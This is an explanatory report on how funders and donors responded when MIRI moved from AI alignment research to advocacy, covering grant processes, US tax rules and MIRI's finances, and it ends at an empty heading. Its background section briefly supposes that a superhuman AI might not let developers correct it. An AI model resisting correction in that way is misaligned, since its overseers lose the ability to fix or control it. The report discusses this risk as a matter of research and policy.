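# How donors responded when AI alignment research groups turned to advocacy

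## The organizations, the donors and the kinds of money

AI alignment research is scientific work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For most of its history it was a small field that relied largely on charitable gifts. One of its oldest organizations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California. From 2023, MIRI and some other groups with roots in alignment research moved most of their effort into advocacy, meaning publicity, briefings for officials and campaigns for new laws. MIRI calls its move a pivot. Donors who had funded research had to decide whether to fund advocacy as well.

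### Why MIRI turned away from research

AI alignment research exists because nobody knows how to write a goal directly into a modern AI system. Developers train the system until its behavior looks right, but it may have learned something that only happens to match what they wanted. With a weak system, they can notice the mistake and retrain. Alignment researchers worry that a system much smarter than people might not let developers correct it.

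MIRI had changed direction several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to reject that theory, and around 2003 the group took up alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on "agent foundations", a mathematical study of how an idealized reasoner should form beliefs and make choices, and in 2017 it began a program that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 program had largely failed.

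In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published a strategy update in which he gave two reasons for MIRI's turn to advocacy. One was pessimism about how much time remained. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median guess was nine years until AI with general, human-level abilities. The other reason was that policymakers and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

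The update set three objectives. In policy, MIRI would try to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In communications, it would explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mostly to support the policy goal. Research would continue, some of it in support of the other two objectives, but probably at a lower priority. Bourgon thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

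By the end of that year MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgment depends on estimates of how hard the problem is and how many years remain, and a donor who is more hopeful about either has good reason to keep funding research. One MIRI staff member also disagreed, arguing in a note to the January update that research remained MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that government advisers and AI companies lacked strong technical arguments more than the public lacked philosophical ones. MIRI never stopped research altogether, and its 2025 fundraising appeal still listed a small amount of in-house alignment work.

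### Four kinds of work

"Advocacy" covers activities that donors treat quite differently, and MIRI has done at least three of the four that matter here.

Technical research produces knowledge about AI systems themselves. Agent foundations is the clearest example. A later example is a report by the MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, who argue that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI leads to misalignment and catastrophe by default. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team described the report in the first newsletter after the pivot.

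Policy researchers study which rules would work and how to enforce them. MIRI started a technical governance team for this in 2024. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in "responsible scaling policies", the AI companies' own promises to add safeguards as their models grow more capable. It would also answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union and the US standards agency NIST. Policy research can overlap with advocacy. In 2026 MIRI published a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China to show that they want to coordinate on AI. The memo is research, but it also counters a common objection to the treaty MIRI wants.

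Public communication is meant to influence public opinion. In early 2023, Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The essay was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. He later gave a TED talk.

Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, typically by asking lawmakers to pass or reject something. The closest example in MIRI's early record is from December 2023, when senators invited Bourgon to a bipartisan Senate forum on AI risk. He was one of sixteen guests and submitted a written statement of MIRI's policy recommendations. Stewart's account does not call this lobbying. A year later, a member of MIRI's communications team replied to a forum post by Roko that MIRI did some work in Washington but that its status as a charity limited it.

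### How each funder decides

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It has no staff to give its money away, so Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, does this. According to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that the couple built a separate organization instead of hiring foundation staff so that other donors could use the same research.

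The separation has limits. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* names Tuna and Moskovitz as the source of most of its grantmaking and of its operating costs. Tuna also chaired the boards of its two main entities, and Moskovitz sat on both. The donors' views could also affect individual grants. According to an older Open Philanthropy page on its methods, at least 90% of a program officer's grantmaking had to be of a kind that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then a leader there, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could spend up to 10% without meeting that test, subject to some basic checks.

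A typical grant now goes through the following steps, as Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes them:

1. An investigator finds a possible grantee, talks to it, and writes a short note for senior staff.
2. If they agree, the investigator studies the case for one to three months, which costs the applicant about 20 hours.
3. Senior leaders read a longer write-up and approve or reject the grant "conditionally".
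4. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as Good Ventures, which makes its own legal checks.

More than 99.5% of the grants that pass the third step have been paid, so the decision is effectively made at that step. The funder also usually starts the process. It occasionally holds open calls, but an organization that no investigator takes up has no regular way to be considered.

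The couple's share of the total has begun to shrink but remains very large. When it was renamed, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given over $4 billion with its help. It had also directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Applicants normally need a small advance, called a speculation grant, to enter a round. A panel of "recommenders" then estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, a figure that usually falls as the grant grows. The recommenders discuss and revise these estimates while Tallinn decides how much weight to give each of them. Software calculates grant amounts from the estimates and weights, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The recommenders come from the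 field. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Bourgon and Soares among the twelve for that year, when the recommended grants totaled $34.33 million.

Under this design, one enthusiast can outweigh several skeptics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the system favors projects "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone likes. In that round, an AI governance lab at Brown University got $326,000 because one three-person panel backed it, though the other two panels gave it nothing. A group whose work divides opinion faces a very different test at Open Philanthropy, where it has to persuade a series of senior staff.

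Since 2025 SFF has also offered matching pledges, which it pays only as other donors give. Applicants who accepted part of their money in this form got a boost in the 2025 evaluation. The pledges were meant partly to make grantees less dependent on SFF.

Individual donors follow no common procedure. MIRI estimates in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that about 350 of them gave to its December 2025 campaign. Some made their money in cryptocurrency, and MIRI has seen such donors give more when that market booms. The same announcement names Moskovitz as the source of a large gift in early 2026 and does not mention Good Ventures. A donor can thus personally fund work that an institution close to him has not funded.

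### What the legal forms allow

US tax law classifies nonprofits by what they may do with their money, and each category is named after its section number in the tax code.

MIRI is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, according to the IRS's summary of the rules, *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*, a charity may not make influencing legislation a substantial part of its activities and may not campaign for or against candidates at all.

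A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare organization". It may lobby without limit, and it may take part in election campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. The IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* states that gifts to these groups are generally not deductible as charitable contributions. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 gift costs that donor $65,000 if it goes to a charity and the full $100,000 if it goes to a 501(c)(4).

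A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. An individual may give an ordinary PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. A super PAC may accept gifts of any size but must spend the money independently of candidates, for instance on its own advertisements. Both must disclose their finances. The FEC, the federal election regulator, also lists people who may not give, including federal contractors and foreign nationals. The ban on foreign nationals matters in this field because it would cover Tallinn, for example, unless he held permanent US residence.

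A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. In an IRS example, a donor puts in $1 million, deducts the whole sum that year, and advises the charity in later years on where to send it. The charity legally controls the money and can refuse the advice. Because the donor has already taken the deduction, the money normally has to go to other charities.

| Recipient | Donor's own money | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
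|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Any amount, normally deductible | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | Any amount, not deductible | Rarely, and only for charitable purposes | Only for charitable purposes, with extra oversight |
| PAC | Up to $5,000 a year, not deductible | No | No |
| Super PAC | Any amount, not deductible | No | No |

Large funders get around some of these legal restrictions by making grants through several entities. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, Good Ventures and a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund among the bodies that pay its grants, and it can fund projects that involve lobbying. SFF asks nonprofit applicants for 2026 to have charity status or a host that has it, although its lists for 2024 and 2025 include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The law makes advocacy more awkward to fund than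 research, but it does not by itself explain why a funder with its own 501(c)(4) would avoid funding advocacy.

### Why a pivot puts income at risk

MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and in its 2024 year-end update it said it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. It thought the change might help fundraising, because the new message was simpler than the old research program and far more people had heard of the problem. But if the money did not come, MIRI expected to have to "drastically change our plans and scale back our ambitions". It had $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years.

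Past donors had chosen to fund research, and they had ways to judge it, since other researchers can read a paper and find errors in it. When a senator changes position or a poll moves, dozens of groups and events may have contributed, so a donor cannot easily tell what one organization's spending achieved. Advocacy can also do harm in a way that failed research seldom does, by leading officials to associate a cause with a message they find extreme.

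A group's record in one kind of work is also weak evidence of how it will do in another. When Coefficient Giving considers a renewal, it looks mainly at progress since the last grant, which is an awkward test for a group that has wound down the program that grant paid for. SFF requires a new application each round and changes its recommenders, so goodwill does not carry over automatically there either. Small donors had the same difficulty. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many of these donors read, one reader commented on a copy of the December 2024 update, asking why anyone should choose MIRI over other AI risk groups when the post described so little finished work. A MIRI employee answered that much of the year had gone into hiring and setting up teams, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal. When that appeal came, in December 2025, someone asked how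 to judge the projects it would pay for. Someone replying for MIRI said that past work offered an outsider little help, because the plans were unlike anything the group had tried, but that its recent book and the publicity around it gave some sign of whether it could succeed at something new.

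## How research donations paid for MIRI's change of course, 2016 to 2024

MIRI could put off that appeal until the end of 2025 because it was still spending earlier donations. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a news organization's collection of MIRI's tax filings, shows about $52 million in contributions and about $28 million in spending from 2016 to 2021. The difference, which donors gave while MIRI was still a research organization, paid for most of the first two years of its change of course.

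### Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was $500,000, which Good Ventures paid in August 2016. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of the grant because it and other donors had found MIRI's work hard to assess. MIRI picked five recent results from its agent foundations program for Open Philanthropy to review. Four of them dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving a sensible probability to a mathematical statement when checking it would take too much computing. Four technical advisors to Open Philanthropy (including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic) and eight outside academics reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

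Only one of the papers impressed the reviewers. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisors also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. (By 2023, most MIRI researchers expected AI to develop in roughly this way.) Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

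Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it did not fully trust its own unfavorable verdict on the research. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not the research was going well. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers in a very small field and thought it useful for some of them to be unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It thought it could have justified giving anything from zero to $1.5 million a year.

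Open Philanthropy gave part of the $500,000 as a reward for MIRI's communication work. Before 2013 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had mainly written for the public, sought to influence intellectuals and co-hosted conferences. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important part in "publicizing and sharpening" the alignment problem, and Open Philanthropy's advisors generally agreed that this deserved some support. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI "often communicates in relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that MIRI's manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI, and could do so again.

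In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support earlier than planned and gave much more, $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very favorable review of "logical induction", MIRI's approach to logical uncertainty, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation who also cared about AI safety. Logical induction was one of the five results from 2016, but no outside academic had reviewed it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. In 2016 it had also worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made few other grants in AI safety. By 2017 it had made several more and was less worried about this.

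Open Philanthropy was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research" after the review, given its advisors' overall views. It wrote that it would not normally make such a grant to a lab based on one review. But it now thought it more plausible that research so different from everyone else's had some real chance of being extremely valuable, so it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI kept growing after 2017, though it published no new argument that the research was working. Good Ventures lists a $150,000 grant in June 2018 to help programmers move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2019 write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, reports $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 money and including a top-up that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750. Both times it saw the pros and cons much as before and left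 the amount to a committee of staff and outside advisors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees and could vote to save part of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. With the two earlier grants, the total was $14.8 million.

The 2020 grant ran for two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) expected to cover about 60% of its budget. The foundation contributed $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided not to work with Delo, and other funders supplied the money.

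### Shrinking campaigns and two very large gifts

MIRI needed a large funder by then because its public campaigns were bringing in less each year. They raised $2.5 million in 2017 and $947,000 in 2018. In December 2019, MIRI hoped to raise $1 million but received $601,120, with no gift above $100,000, according to its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*.

The review lists many possible reasons, and MIRI did not know which mattered most. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, was worth much less than during the 2017 campaign, and some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price. Several others objected to MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default, or felt they could not evaluate an organization that published so little. Outsiders can judge research more easily than advocacy only if the research is published, and by 2019 MIRI was not publishing most of its research.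 Chance could also have played a part, since one to four large donors usually had a strong effect on the total.

A year later MIRI's leaders gave up on the private research as their main effort. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that he was unsure whether MIRI had run the program badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff were leaving. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter. It had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others that year, and wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more.

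MIRI had not announced any such plans when two much larger gifts arrived, both of which it reported in May 2021 in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). One came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given about $1 million in 2017 and now gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry a say in running MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The other was a surprise gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Together the gifts came to about $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI since 2016.

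The anonymous donor also limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and required it to keep the remaining $5.6 million until 2025. MIRI could therefore have spent at most $5 million of the gift by the end of 2022, so at least $10.6 million was left when the pivot began.

Neither gift should be counted as support for advocacy, because MIRI had not yet turned to it and described Buterin's gift as a contribution to its "research program". But both donors gave after MIRI had announced that its main research had largely failed and that it was looking for something else to do. They may have been backing the people at MIRI more than any particular program, though this is a guess.

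### Living on savings

The tax filings show how the money came in and went out, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2017 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
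| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

If Open Philanthropy paid the second half of its grant in 2021 as planned, three donors supplied all but about $1.4 million of that year's contributions. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI could stop spending extra time on fundraising once it had a budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves. At the end of 2021 MIRI had a much larger budget and enough reserves to cover more than four years of spending at that level.

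MIRI used some of that time to look for a new plan. In 2021 and 2022, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it continued its older research on a smaller scale and talked with other people working on AI risk. It also helped set up a shared office for other groups, such as the alignment organization Redwood Research. Spending fell in 2022 and rose again in 2023, when the pivot began.

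From 2023 through 2024, MIRI spent $13.4 million and received $1.8 million in contributions. Investment income covered some of the difference, and about $10 million came from savings. Without the two cryptocurrency gifts, the same spending through 2022 would have left MIRI with less than $4 million at the end of that year. It would then have had to persuade donors to pay for advocacy before it had hired the people to do it, or stay much smaller.

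MIRI received just under $600,000 in contributions in 2024, the lowest total in any year back to 2010 and less than it earned from its investments that year. The low total does not show that supporters left over the pivot, because the steep drop came in 2022, before the pivot, when the large gifts stopped. MIRI had also not run a fundraising campaign since 2019.

### The fundraiser MIRI called off

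MIRI had intended to run a fundraiser in December 2024, but instead it published an update explaining that it had more money than expected (MIRI, 2024). Earlier that year, it had thought its reserves would fall below two years of spending, the minimum it generally tries to hold. But it spent less than planned, and most of its reserves were in stocks and bonds, which did well. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, so its $16 million would last just over two years. MIRI had usually started past fundraisers with less in reserve. At the start of 2020, even after a fundraiser, it had enough for only 1.2 to 1.4 years.

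These projections were a little optimistic. MIRI reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, which closely matches its tax filings, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. Its 2024 filing shows spending of $6.5 million and net assets of $15.2 million. Accounting differences may explain part of the gap, but MIRI had enough money for somewhat less time than it told its donors.

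MIRI hoped the new work would be easier to fund, partly because the case for it had become shorter. MIRI argued that superintelligence will probably cause an extinction-scale catastrophe if people build it before they are ready, that they are nowhere near ready, and that they therefore should not build it. It added that few scientists were explaining this candidly to policymakers or the public, and that MIRI was well placed to do so. Donors could weigh this argument without following any mathematics, which they had needed to do to judge the case for agent foundations.

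MIRI was much less specific about why the new work might be harder to fund, pointing mainly to how much had changed since 2019. It asked donors to signal support early, either by giving in the next few months or by telling MIRI they were considering it, so that it could judge how far it could expand its teams. In the same post, it told readers that it did not urgently need more funds. That was honest, but it weakened the test, because supporters willing to pay for advocacy had little reason to hurry.

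MIRI's reserves let it hire and train new teams without first finding donors to fund them, but it also meant MIRI learned later whether donors approved of the change of course. MIRI held a fundraising campaign in December 2025, when it expected its reserves to fall to $10 million. It raised $3.4 million toward a goal of $6 million.

### No large grant after 2020

Open Philanthropy made no grant to MIRI on the scale of its 2020 grant in the years that followed. MIRI's contributions from all donors totaled $1.6 million in 2022 and less in each of the next two years, too little to include a grant of that size. Open Philanthropy backed little open advocacy in general, which suggests, but does not establish, that it dropped MIRI because of the pivot.

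The dates don't fit that explanation well. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It did keep renewing, as a bet on a long shot, but in December 2020 MIRI's leaders stopped putting their main effort into that research. When the two-year grant ran out, around the start of 2022, MIRI had almost $30 million and much less of a research program left to support. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee that had set the size of the last two large grants. MIRI did not begin its pivot until 2023, so a grantmaker could have decided against another large grant without knowing about the pivot.

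Some evidence, also from 2016, points the other way. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating put off the researchers MIRI most needed to reach. A funder with that opinion would have good reason to hesitate when MIRI decided to make public communication one of its main activities. But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $14 million after recording that complaint, and nothing it wrote about its grants to MIRI connects the end of the large grants with MIRI's advocacy.

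It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy refused a request from MIRI after the pivot. Neither organization seems to have said publicly whether MIRI applied for money, and MIRI's December 2024 update does not mention Open Philanthropy. MIRI may not have applied, since Open Philanthropy usually approached grantees itself and MIRI had enough money in the bank for two years of spending.

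## Why Open Philanthropy backed little open advocacy, 2023 to 2025

After 2023, MIRI was one of many groups that wanted to influence AI policy. Open Philanthropy's staff publicly explained why they were cautious about funding campaigns. They were unsure which policies were right, worried that clumsy campaigning would backfire, and thought other donors suited some groups better. In 2024 Dustin Moskovitz added that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money.

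### Much policy work, little campaigning

Open Philanthropy did fund policy work in Washington. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gives some of the sums. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 it also set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology experts while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's grants database page *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* lists smaller grants of a similar kind, including $828,049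 toward staff salaries at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

These grants paid for research and for people who could advise officials. Groups that openly campaigned for a particular law got much less, and by late 2023 some people in the field were complaining about it.

In December 2023, a commenter on Trevor Levin's *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (2023) complained that Open Philanthropy was "too wary of advocacy, campaigns, lobbying" and that its money had pushed the whole field toward research. Levin had joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team that June, according to Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*. He replied that its strategy was "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but that it had taken a while to hire people who knew the opportunities well enough to fund them.

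When the commenter asked for examples, Levin, speaking only for himself, named two advocates whom Open Philanthropy had funded: the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, and Sam Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank. He did not know in much detail how their efforts were going. Open Philanthropy had backed them because they understood the technical problems and were good at explaining policy ideas to the people who mattered. Both were policy experts making a case to other policy experts.

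Levin liked a wider range of groups. He thought well of the Center for AI Policy, which later failed to find enough funders, and of the European work of the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He was unsure about the protest group PauseAI. He approved of a protest at which activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper, and he thought building public awareness was valuable, but he worried that these activists sometimes overstated their claims. He said he was excited about more advocacy than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund, because its standard for funding was higher and it was sometimes the wrong funder.

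Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy work, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024 that most of its AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". One of his examples was Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. He was describing years of grants, so his statement could be true even if advocacy funding had recently grown somewhat. He attributed the pattern to how little Open Philanthropy knew, and did not mention the staff shortage that Levin had given as the reason 11 months earlier.

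### Not knowing what to campaign for

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risk from AI was, when the worst of it might arrive, and what anyone could do about it. It was also unsure whether to worry more about people losing control of AI or about a few people using AI to gain too much power. Trained experts and good measurements are useful however those questions are resolved, but a campaign for a particular law is useful only if the law is a good one.

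His team therefore spent almost no time promoting particular policies itself. It paid many groups to develop, debate and sometimes advocate policy ideas. Those groups often disagreed, and some pushed for nearly opposite policies.

Open Philanthropy also had a historical model for doing the research first. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it recounts how the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on who would control the Soviet arsenal, and shortly before publication they presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then sponsored the law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The researchers did not need a public campaign, but they had two powerful senators willing to listen. The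 case is also a single success, chosen by a funder that already favored research, and it does not show how many similar reports went unread.

Uncertainty is a good reason not to fund MIRI's campaign for an international halt, which is a very specific demand. It is a weaker reason to avoid all advocacy, because Muehlhauser was quite sure of some things. He wrote in the same post that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, were taking inadequate precautions, and needed substantial regulation. Open Philanthropy could have paid people to tell the public this without choosing among detailed bills.

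Waiting for better knowledge also has risks, which depend on how much time is left. If AI with human-level abilities was about nine years away, as the median MIRI researcher guessed in 2023, a program that trains graduate students might produce results too late. A critic interested in policy made a similar point in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum many alignment researchers read. The critic thought Open Philanthropy's staff saw many ways AI could turn out and wanted smart people thinking about all of them. The critic believed instead that superintelligence was coming and that the priority was to make sure humanity understood the danger. A donor who holds the first view will fund fellowships that someone who holds the second will see as a distraction.

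### The fear of backfire

Levin thought the most important thing was to do advocacy well. He was "very, very nervous" about using bad arguments to win in the short term, and he wanted advocates to avoid claims that were literally true but misleading. He preferred people with a track record in the kind of work they proposed, such as someone who had spent years meeting congressional staff or running campaigns for animals. He also thought some of the most useful advocacy looked a lot like research. Advocates cannot persuade other people of an idea that only alignment specialists understand until somebody writes it up clearly.

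He also wanted advocates to avoid making enemies. AI safety needed some support from both US parties, and it had already alienated many researchers who study bias and fairness in AI. A call for a pause might please the public and still put off the experts policymakers consult. He had a similar objection to Control AI, a campaign group that attacked the AI companies' voluntary safety policies. He agreed that the policies were insufficient, but he thought that calling them harmful, as Control AI did, could discourage companies from adopting any.

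Levin's evidence that bad advocacy does lasting damage was fairly thin. He said people in Congress had complained that AI safety arguments lacked rigor, but he disputed most of their examples. His best-developed case suggested that controversial advocacy can help. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had caused some controversy in Europe, but he thought it had also started a public conversation and given policymakers context. Another group, The Future Society, then had more productive talks with those policymakers. If he was right, a controversial campaign had made a moderate one more effective, and a funder that supports only the moderate kind relies on others to fund the controversial kind.

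The critic on LessWrong claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy go beyond declining grants and try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI plainly to policymakers, on the grounds that the messengers were too inexperienced and the possible harm too great. The critic named no cases, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The critic also thought the practice had eased over time and that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented real harm.

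### Leaving it to other donors

Muehlhauser added in his November 2024 post that Open Philanthropy might pass over a group it liked if another donor could be a better source of money. A policy organization outside the United States may do better with local funders, and other groups may want to avoid a donor with ties to AI companies. He wrote that people could not infer Open Philanthropy's reasons from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong.

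Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists interested in catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on those risks. But he acknowledged that these donors declined most of its recommendations. A group that Good Ventures would not fund depended on one of them agreeing to support it.

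How much that mattered depends on how much the other donors gave. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still made up at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka then conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about.

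Later figures suggest that Habryka was a little too pessimistic. He put Good Ventures' grants through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year. Open Philanthropy reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024, which would be about 14% of the combined total. Habryka argued that it should not get full credit for money that donors might have given anyway. If it gets credit for half of that money, the share drops to about 8%. Either way, Good Ventures gave many times more through Open Philanthropy than all other donors combined. These figures cover every cause, including global health, so they don't show how much was available for AI advocacy.

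### What controversial grants cost Moskovitz

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes for a while. The exits amounted to less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had grown quickly, and it said that working in so many areas "has stretched us too thin". It wanted to concentrate on strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. It added that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that the exits were not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

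Alexander Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up the donors' limited attention. Asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger, its chief executive, said that staff would face somewhat more constraints. He also said that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy about the costs and benefits of the exits.

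Neither announcement listed the areas that Good Ventures had left. Forum users compiled a partial list that included work on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could matter morally. Nobody in that discussion named AI advocacy as one of the areas.

Moskovitz answered questions under Berger's post at length. (He has since deleted his account, so his name no longer appears on the comments, but the replies make clear which are his.) His main point was that a grant takes more than money from a donor. He called energy, attention, stress and political influence "more finite than capital", and said he had tried to cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

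Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that years later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public statement helped only a little. He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent organization that would make its own grants, so that he would not have to answer for each of them. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he came to agree.

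He was annoyed that readers kept summarizing this as a worry about public relations, and he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow" way to look at it. Part of his concern was moral, because he did not want to learn that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. He also admitted that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough, because he had disagreed with too many of its results. He would rather leave some good undone than feel responsible for people he could not keep track of.

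Advocacy groups are an obvious example of grantees that could cause this kind of trouble, because they take sides in public and a donor cannot know in advance what they will say. But Moskovitz did not draw that conclusion himself, and some of what he wrote counts against it. He believed in AI safety and said it already kept him fully occupied. He also said he was willing to live with anxiety about retaliation for his national political work because he had conviction about that work. In early 2026 he personally made a large gift to MIRI, which is hard to explain if he objected to open advocacy as such. His comments better fit a narrower rule, that he would put up with controversy for work he believed in but not on somebody else's recommendation.

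### Habryka's charge and the replies

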